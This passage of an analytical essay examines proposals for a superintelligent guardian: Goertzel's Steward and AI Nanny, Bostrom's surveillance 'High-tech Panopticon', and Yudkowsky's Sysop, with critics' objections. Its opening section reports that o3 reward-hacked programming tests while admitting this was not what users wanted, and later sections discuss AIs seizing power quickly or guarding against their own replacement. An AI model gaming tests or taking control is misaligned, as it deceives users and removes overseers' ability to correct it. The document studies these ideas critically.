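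In October 2017, Hibbard wrote that this century would largely be about things that model human minds "to understand and control them". Goertzel's simulator would build the same kind of models and, he hoped, respect the people it modelled. Hibbard's demand for democratic control makes sense if nobody can tell from the models alone whether a machine will control people or respect them.

### Evidence from current systems

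Existing AI systems sometimes act against what people want even when they can describe it correctly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on some programming tasks by exploiting the way the tests scored its work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

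The o3 result is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. It shows that a machine can state an intention correctly and still act against it, as the con man does. It doesn't show how common this is, or whether the gap between understanding an intention and following it grows or shrinks as systems become more capable. Developers train models of this kind partly by rewarding them for passing tests, so the cheating may come more from those rewards than from any general relation between understanding and caring. OpenAI also didn't build o3 to Goertzel's design, which has sub-units that study individual people and makes joy, growth and choice goals of all its processes. A fairer test of his idea would be to give a small system those goals, let it rewrite itself many times, and check which goals remained.

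## A guardian that watches everyone and holds back dangerous technology

Goertzel's guardian, the Singularity Steward, would stop people from building technology that could kill everyone. It would not have to love or respect anybody to do this. It would leave the dispute over the dam to the two countries unless one of them started developing a plague to use as a weapon. The case for such a guardian depends on the prediction that a handful of people will one day be able to kill everyone else. If that is true, police who arrive after the crime are useless, and somebody has to watch everyone beforehand.

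### The black ball

Bostrom made the most careful version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), fifteen years after Goertzel's essay. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

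Bostrom asks readers to imagine that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that a metal object, two sheets of glass and a battery are enough. Szilard would have to reveal the secret to explain why his colleagues should stop publishing. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and some would guess right. Once the secret was out, people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, and the police may execute on the spot anyone who has the materials.

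Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

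The range of motives matters because it includes people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but one in a million of 8.2 billion people is still 8,200. A few hundred of them could wreck civilisation with the glass-and-battery bomb, and one would be enough with a germ that could kill billions from a single release. The figure of one in a million is a guess, though. Bostrom mentions Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. These groups show that such people exist, but we can't estimate from them how common such people are.

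Bostrom thinks making people kinder would not help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will let one person kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from two to more than a thousand. Cutting the residual from 8,200 people to 4,100 prevents the disaster only if the number required falls between those figures. Secrecy fails because someone else will rediscover the secret, and the threat of punishment won't deter people who don't mind dying. This leaves policing that stops nearly every attempt before it succeeds, which requires watching everyone.

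Some black balls would tempt governments, so watching individuals would not be enough. If a new weapon made it safe to strike first, two frightened states might each rush to use it, however closely they watched their own citizens. Bostrom therefore thinks general protection also requires a global authority that can compel states to cooperate in the gravest cases. If a state refused to monitor its own people, perhaps out of respect for privacy, this authority could force it to. His remedy comes close to a global arbiter with jurisdiction only over threats to civilisation.

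### A camera around every neck

Bostrom imagines a form of extreme surveillance that he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the pictures to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and other people watch the officers for abuse.

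Monitoring everyone might be affordable. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and much of the spending on courts and prisons.

A reader quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an online discussion of an early draft, warned that people would report the panopticon as a policy recommendation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique, did something similar when it called Bostrom's plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote". Its author later admitted to sloppy wording, because Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

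Bostrom says little about those other reasons, partly because he considers them well known, but the ones he mentions are serious. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority persecute people who live differently. People who think everything they do is recorded may become bland and cautious. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative, a danger other writers call lock-in.

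Bostrom nevertheless argues against waiting until a black ball appears. A laboratory might publish a result in *Science* one week, and by the next a blogger might be explaining how to turn it into a weapon. The authorities would have only days or even hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody might switch the system on and use it to impose totalitarian rule. He hopes that good design could reduce the danger, for instance by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system would run, but he does not say how likely this is to work.

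### Why Goertzel wanted a machine to do the watching

The panopticon still relies on human officers to judge what the software finds. In 2004, Goertzel had already considered whether people could do this job at all. He listed six ways to handle technologies that might let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth:

1. People could renounce advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy and others had suggested. Goertzel was highly sceptical, because most people will not give up technologies they enjoy.
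2. They could change their culture so that fewer of them wanted to destroy others. Goertzel had grown up among Marxists and found it hard to be optimistic about perfecting humanity in this way.
3. They could develop technical and cultural safeguards. He found this somewhat plausible, but a single technology that was hard to safeguard could still kill everyone.
4. They could use genetic engineering or direct changes to the brain to weaken the destructive impulse. He thought this might work, but that many people would refuse it.
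5. They could create AIs less destructively irrational than humans and let them take charge of other dangerous technologies.
6. They could create AIs that were more intelligent than humans but did not try to improve themselves, and whose purpose was to keep people away from dangerous technologies.

He thought that changing the brain and the two kinds of AI had the best odds. AI appealed to him partly because a small group could build it and affect the whole world even if most people were confused or hostile. People who object to the arbiter would probably give this as their main reason.

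Goertzel thought safeguards could work only in a worldwide police state, and perhaps not even there, because hackers and terrorists would find ways around the surveillance. He suspected that effective surveillance would need an artificial mind to go through so much data. The Singularity Steward would pick out people who were plotting against the established order or whose thinking might lead to dangerous technology. He suggested it might work with scientists to scan human brains worldwide in real time, looking for murderous thoughts and for thoughts about building molecular assemblers (machines that build objects from individual molecules), self-modifying AIs, or minds that could rival the Steward.

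In extreme cases, the Steward might alter the brains of AI researchers who were determined to start the singularity on their own. Goertzel was designing a self-modifying AI at the time, so the Steward would presumably have flagged him early. He called altering researchers' brains fascistic but acknowledged that it might be the best option.

The machine might be a safer watcher than officials because it would have no private interests. A police officer with access to everyone's thoughts could sell them or spy on his former wife. Goertzel (2011) argued in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems. This is a reasonable point about the machine, but people would still choose its goals, and power could corrupt them before they did.

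The Steward would also avoid the repeated rewriting that made the goals of Goertzel's AI Buddha hard to predict. Its main goal would be to keep itself and humanity as much the same as possible, and it would increase its own intelligence only in response to an outside threat, such as an alien invasion.

However, rebels would keep inventing ways to hide, and if the Steward learned too little about them, somebody would eventually get past it. But if it learned a great deal, its builders could be less sure that it still behaved as it had when they tested it. Goertzel's argument shows only that the Steward avoids the hardest version of this problem.

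### False alarms

Brain scanning would also face a statistical problem, because plotters are so rare. Suppose that one person in a million among 8.2 billion is plotting mass murder, and that the scan is right 99.9 percent of the time, for plotters and innocent people alike. It would miss about 8 of the 8,200 plotters and wrongly flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

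Bostrom guesses that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If every alarm led straight to prison, this scan would jail a thousand innocent people for every real plotter. The table shows how better accuracy or a second check would change the result.

| Method | Plotters it misses | Innocent people it flags | Share of alarms that are true |
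|---|---|---|---|
| One scan, right 99.9% of the time | 8 | 8.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| One scan, right 99.99% of the time | 1 | 820,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One scan, right 99.9999% of the time | Probably none | 8,200 | 1 in 2 |
| Two independent scans, each right 99.9% of the time, that must agree | 16 | 8,200 | 1 in 2 |
| Two such scans, when a tenth of the innocent people who fail the first also fail the second | 16 | 820,000 | 1 in 100 |

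Adding a second scan protects innocent people as well as making the first a thousand times more accurate, but only if the two make unrelated mistakes. This is unlikely if both look for the same thing. Both may well flag a virologist who thinks about epidemics all day, or a novelist planning a fictional poisoning. Requiring two scans to agree also doubles the number of plotters who escape. Sixteen escaped plotters might be tolerable if each could only blow up a building, but one is too many if he can release a germ that kills billions. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone would catch more plotters, but it would also flag more innocent people.

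Scanning in real time makes matters worse because people have new thoughts every day. If the 99.9 percent scan ran once a day and its mistakes on different days were unrelated, about three in ten innocent people would fail it at least once a year.

The outcome then depends on what happens after an alarm. If a human officer spent ten minutes on each of 8.2 million cases, the work would take about 171,000 eight-hour shifts. A world government could staff that many shifts every day. In the panopticon, the officer can look through the camera and see whether the suspect is holding a laboratory flask or cooking. An officer who receives a report of a murderous thought may have nothing more to check, because many people have wished their employer dead without acting on it. So the Steward would need cameras as well as scans, or it would have to act on thoughts alone.

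### Who would build it

A Steward that worked as Goertzel hoped could oversee something like a utopia, with cheap food and power and small city-states where like-minded people lived as they chose. Growth would continue in harmless fields such as mathematics and music. The Steward and selected scientists would study more dangerous technologies very slowly, and would move toward a singularity only if the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. Goertzel called this approach Cautious Developmentalism. He saw politics as the main obstacle. He thought the most likely builder of a Steward was a power bloc that wanted to use it for its own purposes.

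He saw two ways around this. The world's political systems might become more rational and ethical first, or a fairly small group with good intentions might build the Steward before anyone else did. That group could be an international team of scientists, or part of a government or the United Nations. The second way is hard to reconcile with his view that no tiny research team should choose a superintelligence's principles. Outsiders would also have trouble telling such a group from a power bloc, which would describe its intentions in much the same way.

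Goertzel preferred to build the Steward from everyone's minds. He took up the idea of a Global Brain, a larger mind with an intelligence of its own, formed by people and computers in close communication. Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen and Peter Russell had also explored this idea. Goertzel called any such shared mind a "mindplex". In his Global Brain Mindplex, an AI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and send these back. People would respond with new thoughts, which the AI would collect in turn. Unlike the Universal Mind Simulator, which would study people one at a time, the Mindplex would merge their thoughts into a whole. Goertzel saw no reason why one machine could not do both.

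Part of the Mindplex's appeal is that a guardian made from everyone's thoughts would belong to no faction. Goertzel hoped it might create the rational institutions that people had failed to create for themselves. But he wanted its builders to have a great deal of money, a talent for working together and "genuinely broad-minded positive ethical intentions", so building it would come close to requiring the good institutions it was supposed to create.

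The merging also weakens the safeguard in Cautious Developmentalism, which bars the Steward from moving toward a singularity until the vast majority of people agree. A Mindplex would be putting ideas into the minds of the people whose agreement it needed. Whether it persuaded them honestly or just kept going until they agreed, their agreement would no longer be an independent check on the machine.

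### The AI Nanny

Seven years later, Goertzel returned to the idea of a guardian under a friendlier name, the AI Nanny, and added a time limit. Like a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary.

The AI Nanny would be more intelligent than people, but not too dramatically so, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people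 would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who suggested it was misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel's argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises. First, nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, they also become less able to monitor what others are developing. Fourth, an AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable, so its control would have to be temporary. He considered the first four likely but not certain, and concluded that trying to build an AI Nanny was probably a good idea.

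*Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), an academic version of the proposal, was less definite that the nanny would step down. It allowed for an AI Nanny that would hold back the singularity forever, as well as one that would delay it until people understood it better. The paper took up the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if no singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have decided not to bring it about.

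Even the 200-year term could be extended. The AI Nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI, but until then its job includes stopping people from building anything that could threaten it. If the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel suggested launching the AI Nanny again for a couple of hundred more. Some people complained that a solution after 20 years would leave them waiting another 180. He answered that they would be alive and having a good time, and that a little patience is a virtue.

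Goertzel also considered the objection that the developers might secretly program the AI Nanny to obey only them. He thought they would hesitate, because others might suspect it and torture them for the password, and that an open, democratic development process would further reduce the risk. Another objection was that the AI Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who told it that it had misinterpreted them. Goertzel admitted that this problem had no perfect solution. To the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, he replied only "Oops." He agreed that the idea was odious, but said that government was too, and asked critics for a realistic alternative that was less odious.

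Some readers objected in comments under the article. One thought that rivals would build their own human-level AIs while Goertzel was still working on his. Another wrote that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression".

The most damaging published reply disputes the premise that an AI Nanny would be easier to build. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* reports that Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon thought a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that is reliably good for people. Goertzel is right that the AI Nanny's builders could skip one difficult problem, keeping a machine's goals stable while it radically improves itself. But they would still have to make the machine understand what counts as harm, what a majority would oppose and when a critic has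 a good point. A mistake about any of these would matter as much in an AI Nanny as in a more intelligent machine, because the AI Nanny would have the surveillance and the robots from the start.

Goertzel made this harder by raising the guardian's intelligence. In 2004 he proposed a guardian only a bit smarter than people. By 2011, when critics asked how the AI Nanny would spot a dangerous invention, he told them to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison makes it more plausible that the AI Nanny would catch the inventors, but a supervisor that much smarter than people seems less likely to change course because one of them raised a thoughtful objection.

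### The Humanoids

Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* describes a swarm of robots that guard humanity in much this way. Goertzel brought up the novel because its society resembles his utopia under the Steward. He thought the robots' one tragic flaw was that they valued human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. Guardians with those values would take away a mountaineer's ropes if she would be happier at home, and if she missed the mountains, they would try to stop her missing them.

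Goertzel answered that a Steward could value free will as much as happiness, or more, and interfere only when people's choices seemed likely to endanger humanity's survival. The mountaineer could keep her ropes, since she is risking only her own life.

This answers the novel fairly well, but how much freedom people had would still depend on which technologies turned out to be dangerous. If mass murder required access to one of a few specialised laboratories, the Steward could watch those and leave everyone else alone. But if anyone could make a bomb from metal, glass and a battery, even a Steward that cared deeply about free will would have to search every house for glass.

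## A superintelligence that enforces consent everywhere: the Sysop scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined the Sysop, a superintelligence that runs underneath all the matter in the Solar System, as an operating system runs underneath the programs on a computer. Goertzel's Steward watches people from outside and would have to search houses for glass, whereas the Sysop would already be present in it. People could do as they liked with their own matter, but any attempt to harm another person without that person's consent would fail.

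### From the Transition Guide to the Sysop

The scenario starts with a seed AI, a program designed to understand and improve itself. If it is Friendly and reaches superintelligence, it becomes what Yudkowsky called the Transition Guide, which takes humanity from the present world to whatever lies beyond the singularity. The Guide first has to decide how much of the future it should determine, and whether it should acquire the power to do so.

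Yudkowsky thought the Guide should acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could. Like Goertzel after him, he believed that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved, and that other kinds of mind need not share this weakness. He added that his advice held only if this belief was true, and that the Guide would have to judge that for itself.

If the Guide agreed with Yudkowsky, it would take the quickest route to nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom. He thought that an AI able to predict how proteins fold could design the first of these machines and order the parts from commercial DNA and protein laboratories. The Guide would then build a Sysop or become one. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and let everyone choose whether to upload their minds into computers or stay on Earth, perhaps only while they thought about it. Those who uploaded would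 receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System (there were about six billion people at the time).

The sweep comes before the offer, which is awkward for a machine that enforces consent. The offer also doesn't include a life without the Sysop. Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, so that nobody there could attack the others or create an AI on a home computer and torment it.

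The equal shares need protection too, because uploads could copy themselves quickly. If the Sysop divided the Solar System again after each birth, everyone would soon be poor. Yudkowsky suggested dividing it once and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough matter or computing power to live on. He thought it fair to leave Earth to those who stayed if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth's share is about three millionths, so about 18,000 people would be enough.

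Yudkowsky called the Sysop a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do almost anything people asked, including making them superintelligent, but would refuse to kill someone, take more than a person's share, or upload anyone who didn't want it. Someone who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at someone else's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

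### How much a judge of consent has to know

The Sysop needs to know very little about anyone's mind to stop the laser. The owner of the house hasn't agreed to lose it, and the Sysop can treat silence as a refusal. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, an exchange about the scenario, a critic asked how much computation it would take to examine every possible course of society and pick the best. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would only have to be friendly and leave individuals their choices, and that he was not proposing to tell it to create the best of all possible worlds.

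A Sysop would not have to act on people's plans either. In June 2002, Eugen Leitl, a persistent critic on the Extropians list, asked about enforcement that physically blocks an act and enforcement that adjusts a person's planning so that he never attempts it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, answered that the first seemed fine to him and the second was "entirely evil". A Sysop that waits until someone pulls the trigger would avoid most of the Steward's false alarms, because it would not have to guess which murderous thoughts were serious.

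Consent is harder to judge when someone has said yes. A widow who signs her money over to a con man has agreed to it. To see what is wrong, the Sysop has to know that she expects him to marry her and that he doesn't intend to. The problem gets worse if some citizens become superintelligent and others don't. A superintelligent neighbour could probably talk an ordinary person into giving up her share of the Solar System without lying. If the Sysop accepts every yes, people who decline to be enhanced may soon own nothing. If it tries to work out what they would agree to if they understood more, it has to model their reasons, and it has started to do something like coherent extrapolated volition.

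The Sysop also has to know what counts as a person. Justin Corwin asked whether he could run a simulation of roughly human-level minds, most of which would get hurt, and delete them afterwards. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied by asking whether Corwin would like to find out that he was a model in someone's imagination and had no rights. Corwin would have to keep his simulation too coarse to produce a citizen. To enforce this, the Sysop would have to inspect everyone's computations and tell which were sentient, which nobody currently knows how to do.

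Consent can't settle the dispute over the dam until somebody decides who owns the river. If the farmers own the June water, the government is taking it without their consent, but if the government owns it, the farmers are demanding something that isn't theirs. The Sysop's rule assumes that property has already been divided, and giving each person a six-billionth share of the Solar System does little for people who want a particular valley because their dead are buried there.

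Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to know far more about people than the simple cases require. He thought it would eventually cross what he called the Bayesian Boundary, the point at which it could anticipate anything its programmers might tell it. It would do this by tracking the few hundred or few thousand interacting "chunks" that he believed describe a human mind at a high level. It would then follow any instruction the programmers would have given for valid reasons, even if they never gave it. He was not discussing consent between citizens, but a Sysop that treated consent the same way could stop asking people and act on its predictions. People might object even if the predictions were right, just as a patient who would certainly have agreed to an operation may still be angry that it was done without asking.

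### Diaspora and the deck of cards

Yudkowsky's case for having only one Sysop starts from *Diaspora*, a 1997 novel by Greg Egan. Most people in it are uploads who live in communities called polises, each on its own computer. A few remain on Earth in biological bodies. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and the polises live in peace. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why the peace holds when one aggressor is enough to start a war.

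Suppose each new superintelligence founds its own polis. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually, one is an aggressor, and it devours everyone who isn't already protected by an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to going through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

He gave no probabilities, but the argument can be put in numbers. If each new superintelligence has an independent chance p of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one of n is an aggressor is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, that chance is 63 percent after 100 superintelligences and 95 percent after 300. The table shows how the result changes if the 1 percent risks are not independent or if the risk changes over time.

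| Assumption about the risk | Chance of at least one aggressor after 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1%, independent | 63% | 95% |
| All are copies of one design, which has a 1% chance of being an aggressor | 1% | 1% |
| Equally likely to be 0.01% for all of them or 1.99% for all of them | 44% | 51% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth with each new one | 18% | 18% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a hundredth with each new one | 82% | Nearly 100% |

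Independence is doubtful because engineers copy one another's designs and mistakes. In the second row, they all copy one design, so either every superintelligence is an aggressor or none is. If all are, nobody is left to resist them. In the third row, researchers have either learned how to make superintelligences safe or they haven't, and the average risk is still 1 percent. Shared flaws make it less likely that any aggressor appears, but if one does, there may be many.

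The risk might fall if the first good superintelligences helped check later designs. If it fell fast enough, as in the fourth row, the total risk would stay limited no matter how many people built superintelligences. But Yudkowsky expected growing computing power to make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. Less skilled people could then build an AI, and the risk would rise.

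The argument also depends on the aggressor winning. If the existing superintelligences could stop 99 percent of aggressors, the chance that one got through would be only 3 percent after 300 new superintelligences, though it would reach 63 percent after 10,000. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Anders Sandberg (2001) questioned the assumption that some technologies are so instantly devastating that as few beings as possible should handle them. He preferred a society that kept growing and spreading out, where disasters would happen but countermeasures would also emerge. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse. His approach also accepts some disasters in order to avoid a final one, which is harder to justify to the people those disasters would kill.

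The first superintelligence is equally likely to be an aggressor whether or not it becomes a Sysop, and an aggressor with no rivals wins either way. The Sysop scenario adds the danger that the first superintelligence may mean well but be mistaken. If it had a slightly wrong idea of consent, it would be a bad neighbour while running a single polis, but as the Sysop it would impose the mistake on everyone.

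### The sealed community

Yudkowsky thought the result would be even worse if defences became too strong for any aggressor to break through. The rulers of a polis could then create and torture trillions of people, and nobody outside could stop them. He called such a place a "hell polis".

If attack is stronger than defence, one aggressor can destroy everyone who is unprotected. If defence is stronger, one tyrant can do as he likes within his own territory. The Sysop is supposed to solve both problems by taking control before any aggressor or tyrant can. People could still live in separate communities under their own rules, which Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a sentient being.

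The second argument is harder to weaken with numbers, because the tyrant only has to be left alone and doesn't need to win a war. However, it requires that nobody can ever breach his walls and that his neighbours fail to look inside before the walls go up. A Sysop that failed behind such defences would be a hell polis the size of the Solar System, with nobody outside to notice.

### The dispute on the mailing lists

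Yudkowsky challenged the scenario's critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but a Sysop would forbid. He ruled out intangible answers, such as having full control of one's own nanobots. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied by asking whether a person could leave for a universe of his own, whether he could take a friend, and whether all the citizens could agree to leave the Sysop behind.

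Yudkowsky told Corwin the same night that a starship would have to be made of matter, and all the matter in the Solar System would be "SysopMatter". Anything the travellers built on arrival would be SysopMatter too, so they could go wherever they liked but would bring the Sysop with them. Fehlinger seems to have met the challenge, since leaving the Sysop behind is a concrete thing that people could not do. Yudkowsky's reason for forbidding it was that a torturer could leave too.

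Fehlinger also worried that the Sysop might change in some unforeseen way, because "forever is such a long time". Even small risks add up over time. If a Sysop had a constant one in 10,000 chance of going wrong each year, the chance that it had failed would reach 63 percent after 10,000 years. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly superintelligence would choose the role of Sysop rather than be programmed for it, and would drop the role if the scenario broke down. People could then leave without it, though torture might return to the universe. This reply covers a Sysop that stays Friendly while its plan fails, but one that was no longer Friendly might not recognize the failure.

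In August, Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who rules badly because he can't know what everybody wants. He argued that a Sysop would have to handle about as much information as the whole society did. Whenever any part of the society grew more complex, the Sysop would have to grow too, until most of the society's resources went into monitoring itself. Brian Atkins (2001) of the Singularity Institute replied in the same thread that the Sysop only had to be as intelligent as the most complex single being in its territory. Once it had worked out something new, it could store the result and send copies of itself wherever they were needed. This would work fairly well for machines that stay as they are, but less well for people, because they keep changing and can conspire. Fehlinger had already pointed out that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of its citizens acting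 together.

Sandberg also thought some threats would be undecidable, meaning no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous. Atkins asked for an example and said the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself to find out what it did. But simulation can't settle every case, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may misbehave on the next. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A Sysop could avoid much of this difficulty by blocking harmful acts as they happened, without predicting them, but this would fail if the first harmful act disabled the Sysop.

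Atkins's main argument was that "all it takes is one Blight to wipe us out", a reference to the malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. He compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. But Americans can amend their constitution, and officials often have to be made to obey it. The Sysop might change its mind, as Atkins said, but nobody could make it.

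In *Re: Sysop yet again* (December 2001), Jeff Bone doubted that a Sysop could keep people safe. He recalled an actuary's estimate that accidents would limit the average life to about 600 years even if disease, old age and violence disappeared. Atkins had suggested that a Sysop could warn people of dangers it couldn't prevent and let them decide what to do. Bone replied that a timely warning would require a very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. Atkins thought a superintelligence could predict or eliminate earthquakes, so Bone gave supernovas and clouds of dark matter as other examples.

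Atkins said that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 percent of bad things. But that benefit may not justify giving one machine control of all matter. Bone made a similar point about safety and liberty, citing the loss of civil liberties after the 11 September attacks.

He also objected to Atkins's description of the Sysop's purpose as creating the "most perfect universe possible". Bone doubted that everyone could agree on what this meant. Yudkowsky's version is easier to defend on this point, because people who disagree about what a perfect universe is can still agree that they don't want to be shot.

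Atkins said that an AI that stayed Friendly would not turn into something that wasn't worth the risk. Bone correctly called this a tautology. If "Friendly" means making good decisions, then a Friendly AI will make a good decision about becoming a Sysop, but it doesn't follow that a real machine will be Friendly. Bone still called the project "the best shot we've got today" and said he was rooting for it.

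### A prediction and not a decision

The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick had proposed other names for the Sysop, including Prefect, Custodian and Steward, three years before Goertzel used "Steward". In a reply that he forwarded to the Extropians list under the heading *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that such names made people think of a human in authority. He thought many critics objected to the wrong thing because they assumed that a mind in charge would boss them around. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere with your sex life could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics that made interference impossible. He also mentioned Gordon Worley's "Unix Scenario", in which the underlying system isn't conscious. He thought it would frighten people less but was less plausible.

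He then said that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether anything like it was needed. He discussed the Sysop only to show that the danger of war between superhuman minds had at least one conceivable solution.

Leitl still objected that absolute enforcement was intrinsically evil, whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between blocking a shot and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the block works better and causes less fear. He gave the example of slavery, saying that a Sysop could fully enforce the ban that societies now enforce imperfectly.

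The example also supports Leitl's position. For much of history the law protected slavery, and people who hid runaway slaves were criminals. Perfect enforcement of those laws would have stopped every escape. People who can break a law have some protection against its mistakes, so the case for perfect enforcement depends on having the right rules from the start, or a reliable way to correct them.

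### Whether a Friendly AI could accept that nobody should have such power

*Creating Friendly AI* had already tried to show that critics need not fear a decision by the programmers. Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's final goals from its means of reaching them. He imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer instead of joining a party.

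He thought the Sysop was a question of this kind. He treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim, along with the claim that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket. If either was true, a Friendly AI would discover this and create many independent civilisations. He would also lose his reason for expecting a Sysop if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger.

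This does answer critics who thought Yudkowsky was committed to a Sysop whatever the evidence, and it lets them argue usefully about whether the dangers are real. But some of the claims on his list are not purely factual, such as the claims that it is morally unacceptable to implement any single moral rule and that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh that of people in hell polises. Even if we knew how many people would be frustrated and how badly, we would still need a moral judgment to decide how many people irritated by a Sysop outweigh one person under torture.

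The larger difficulty is that the machine would be deciding whether any single entity, including itself, can be trusted with power. If none can, then nobody should trust one to make that decision. A trustworthy AI and an untrustworthy one might both conclude that a single entity can be trusted, and by then the Transition Guide would already be powerful enough for its answer to be final. Leitl made much the same point when he told Yudkowsky that people who build an entity to make a decision are making a decision too.

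Yudkowsky replied that the builders should have no special influence over the result. A Friendly AI would learn how its programmers reasoned about morality without simply adopting their conclusions, and it would keep nothing peculiar to them. If Leitl's argument was better than Yudkowsky's, the AI should side with Leitl. This would make the AI fair between the two men, but Leitl's complaint was that no one should build it.

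### What became of the scenario

In August 2001, two months after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared, Atkins said that the Singularity Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of a Transition Guide. On 6 December, in another reply in the *Politics of Dancing* thread, Yudkowsky wrote in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with the singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote. About six minutes later, he forwarded his defence of the scenario to the same list at Broderick's request.

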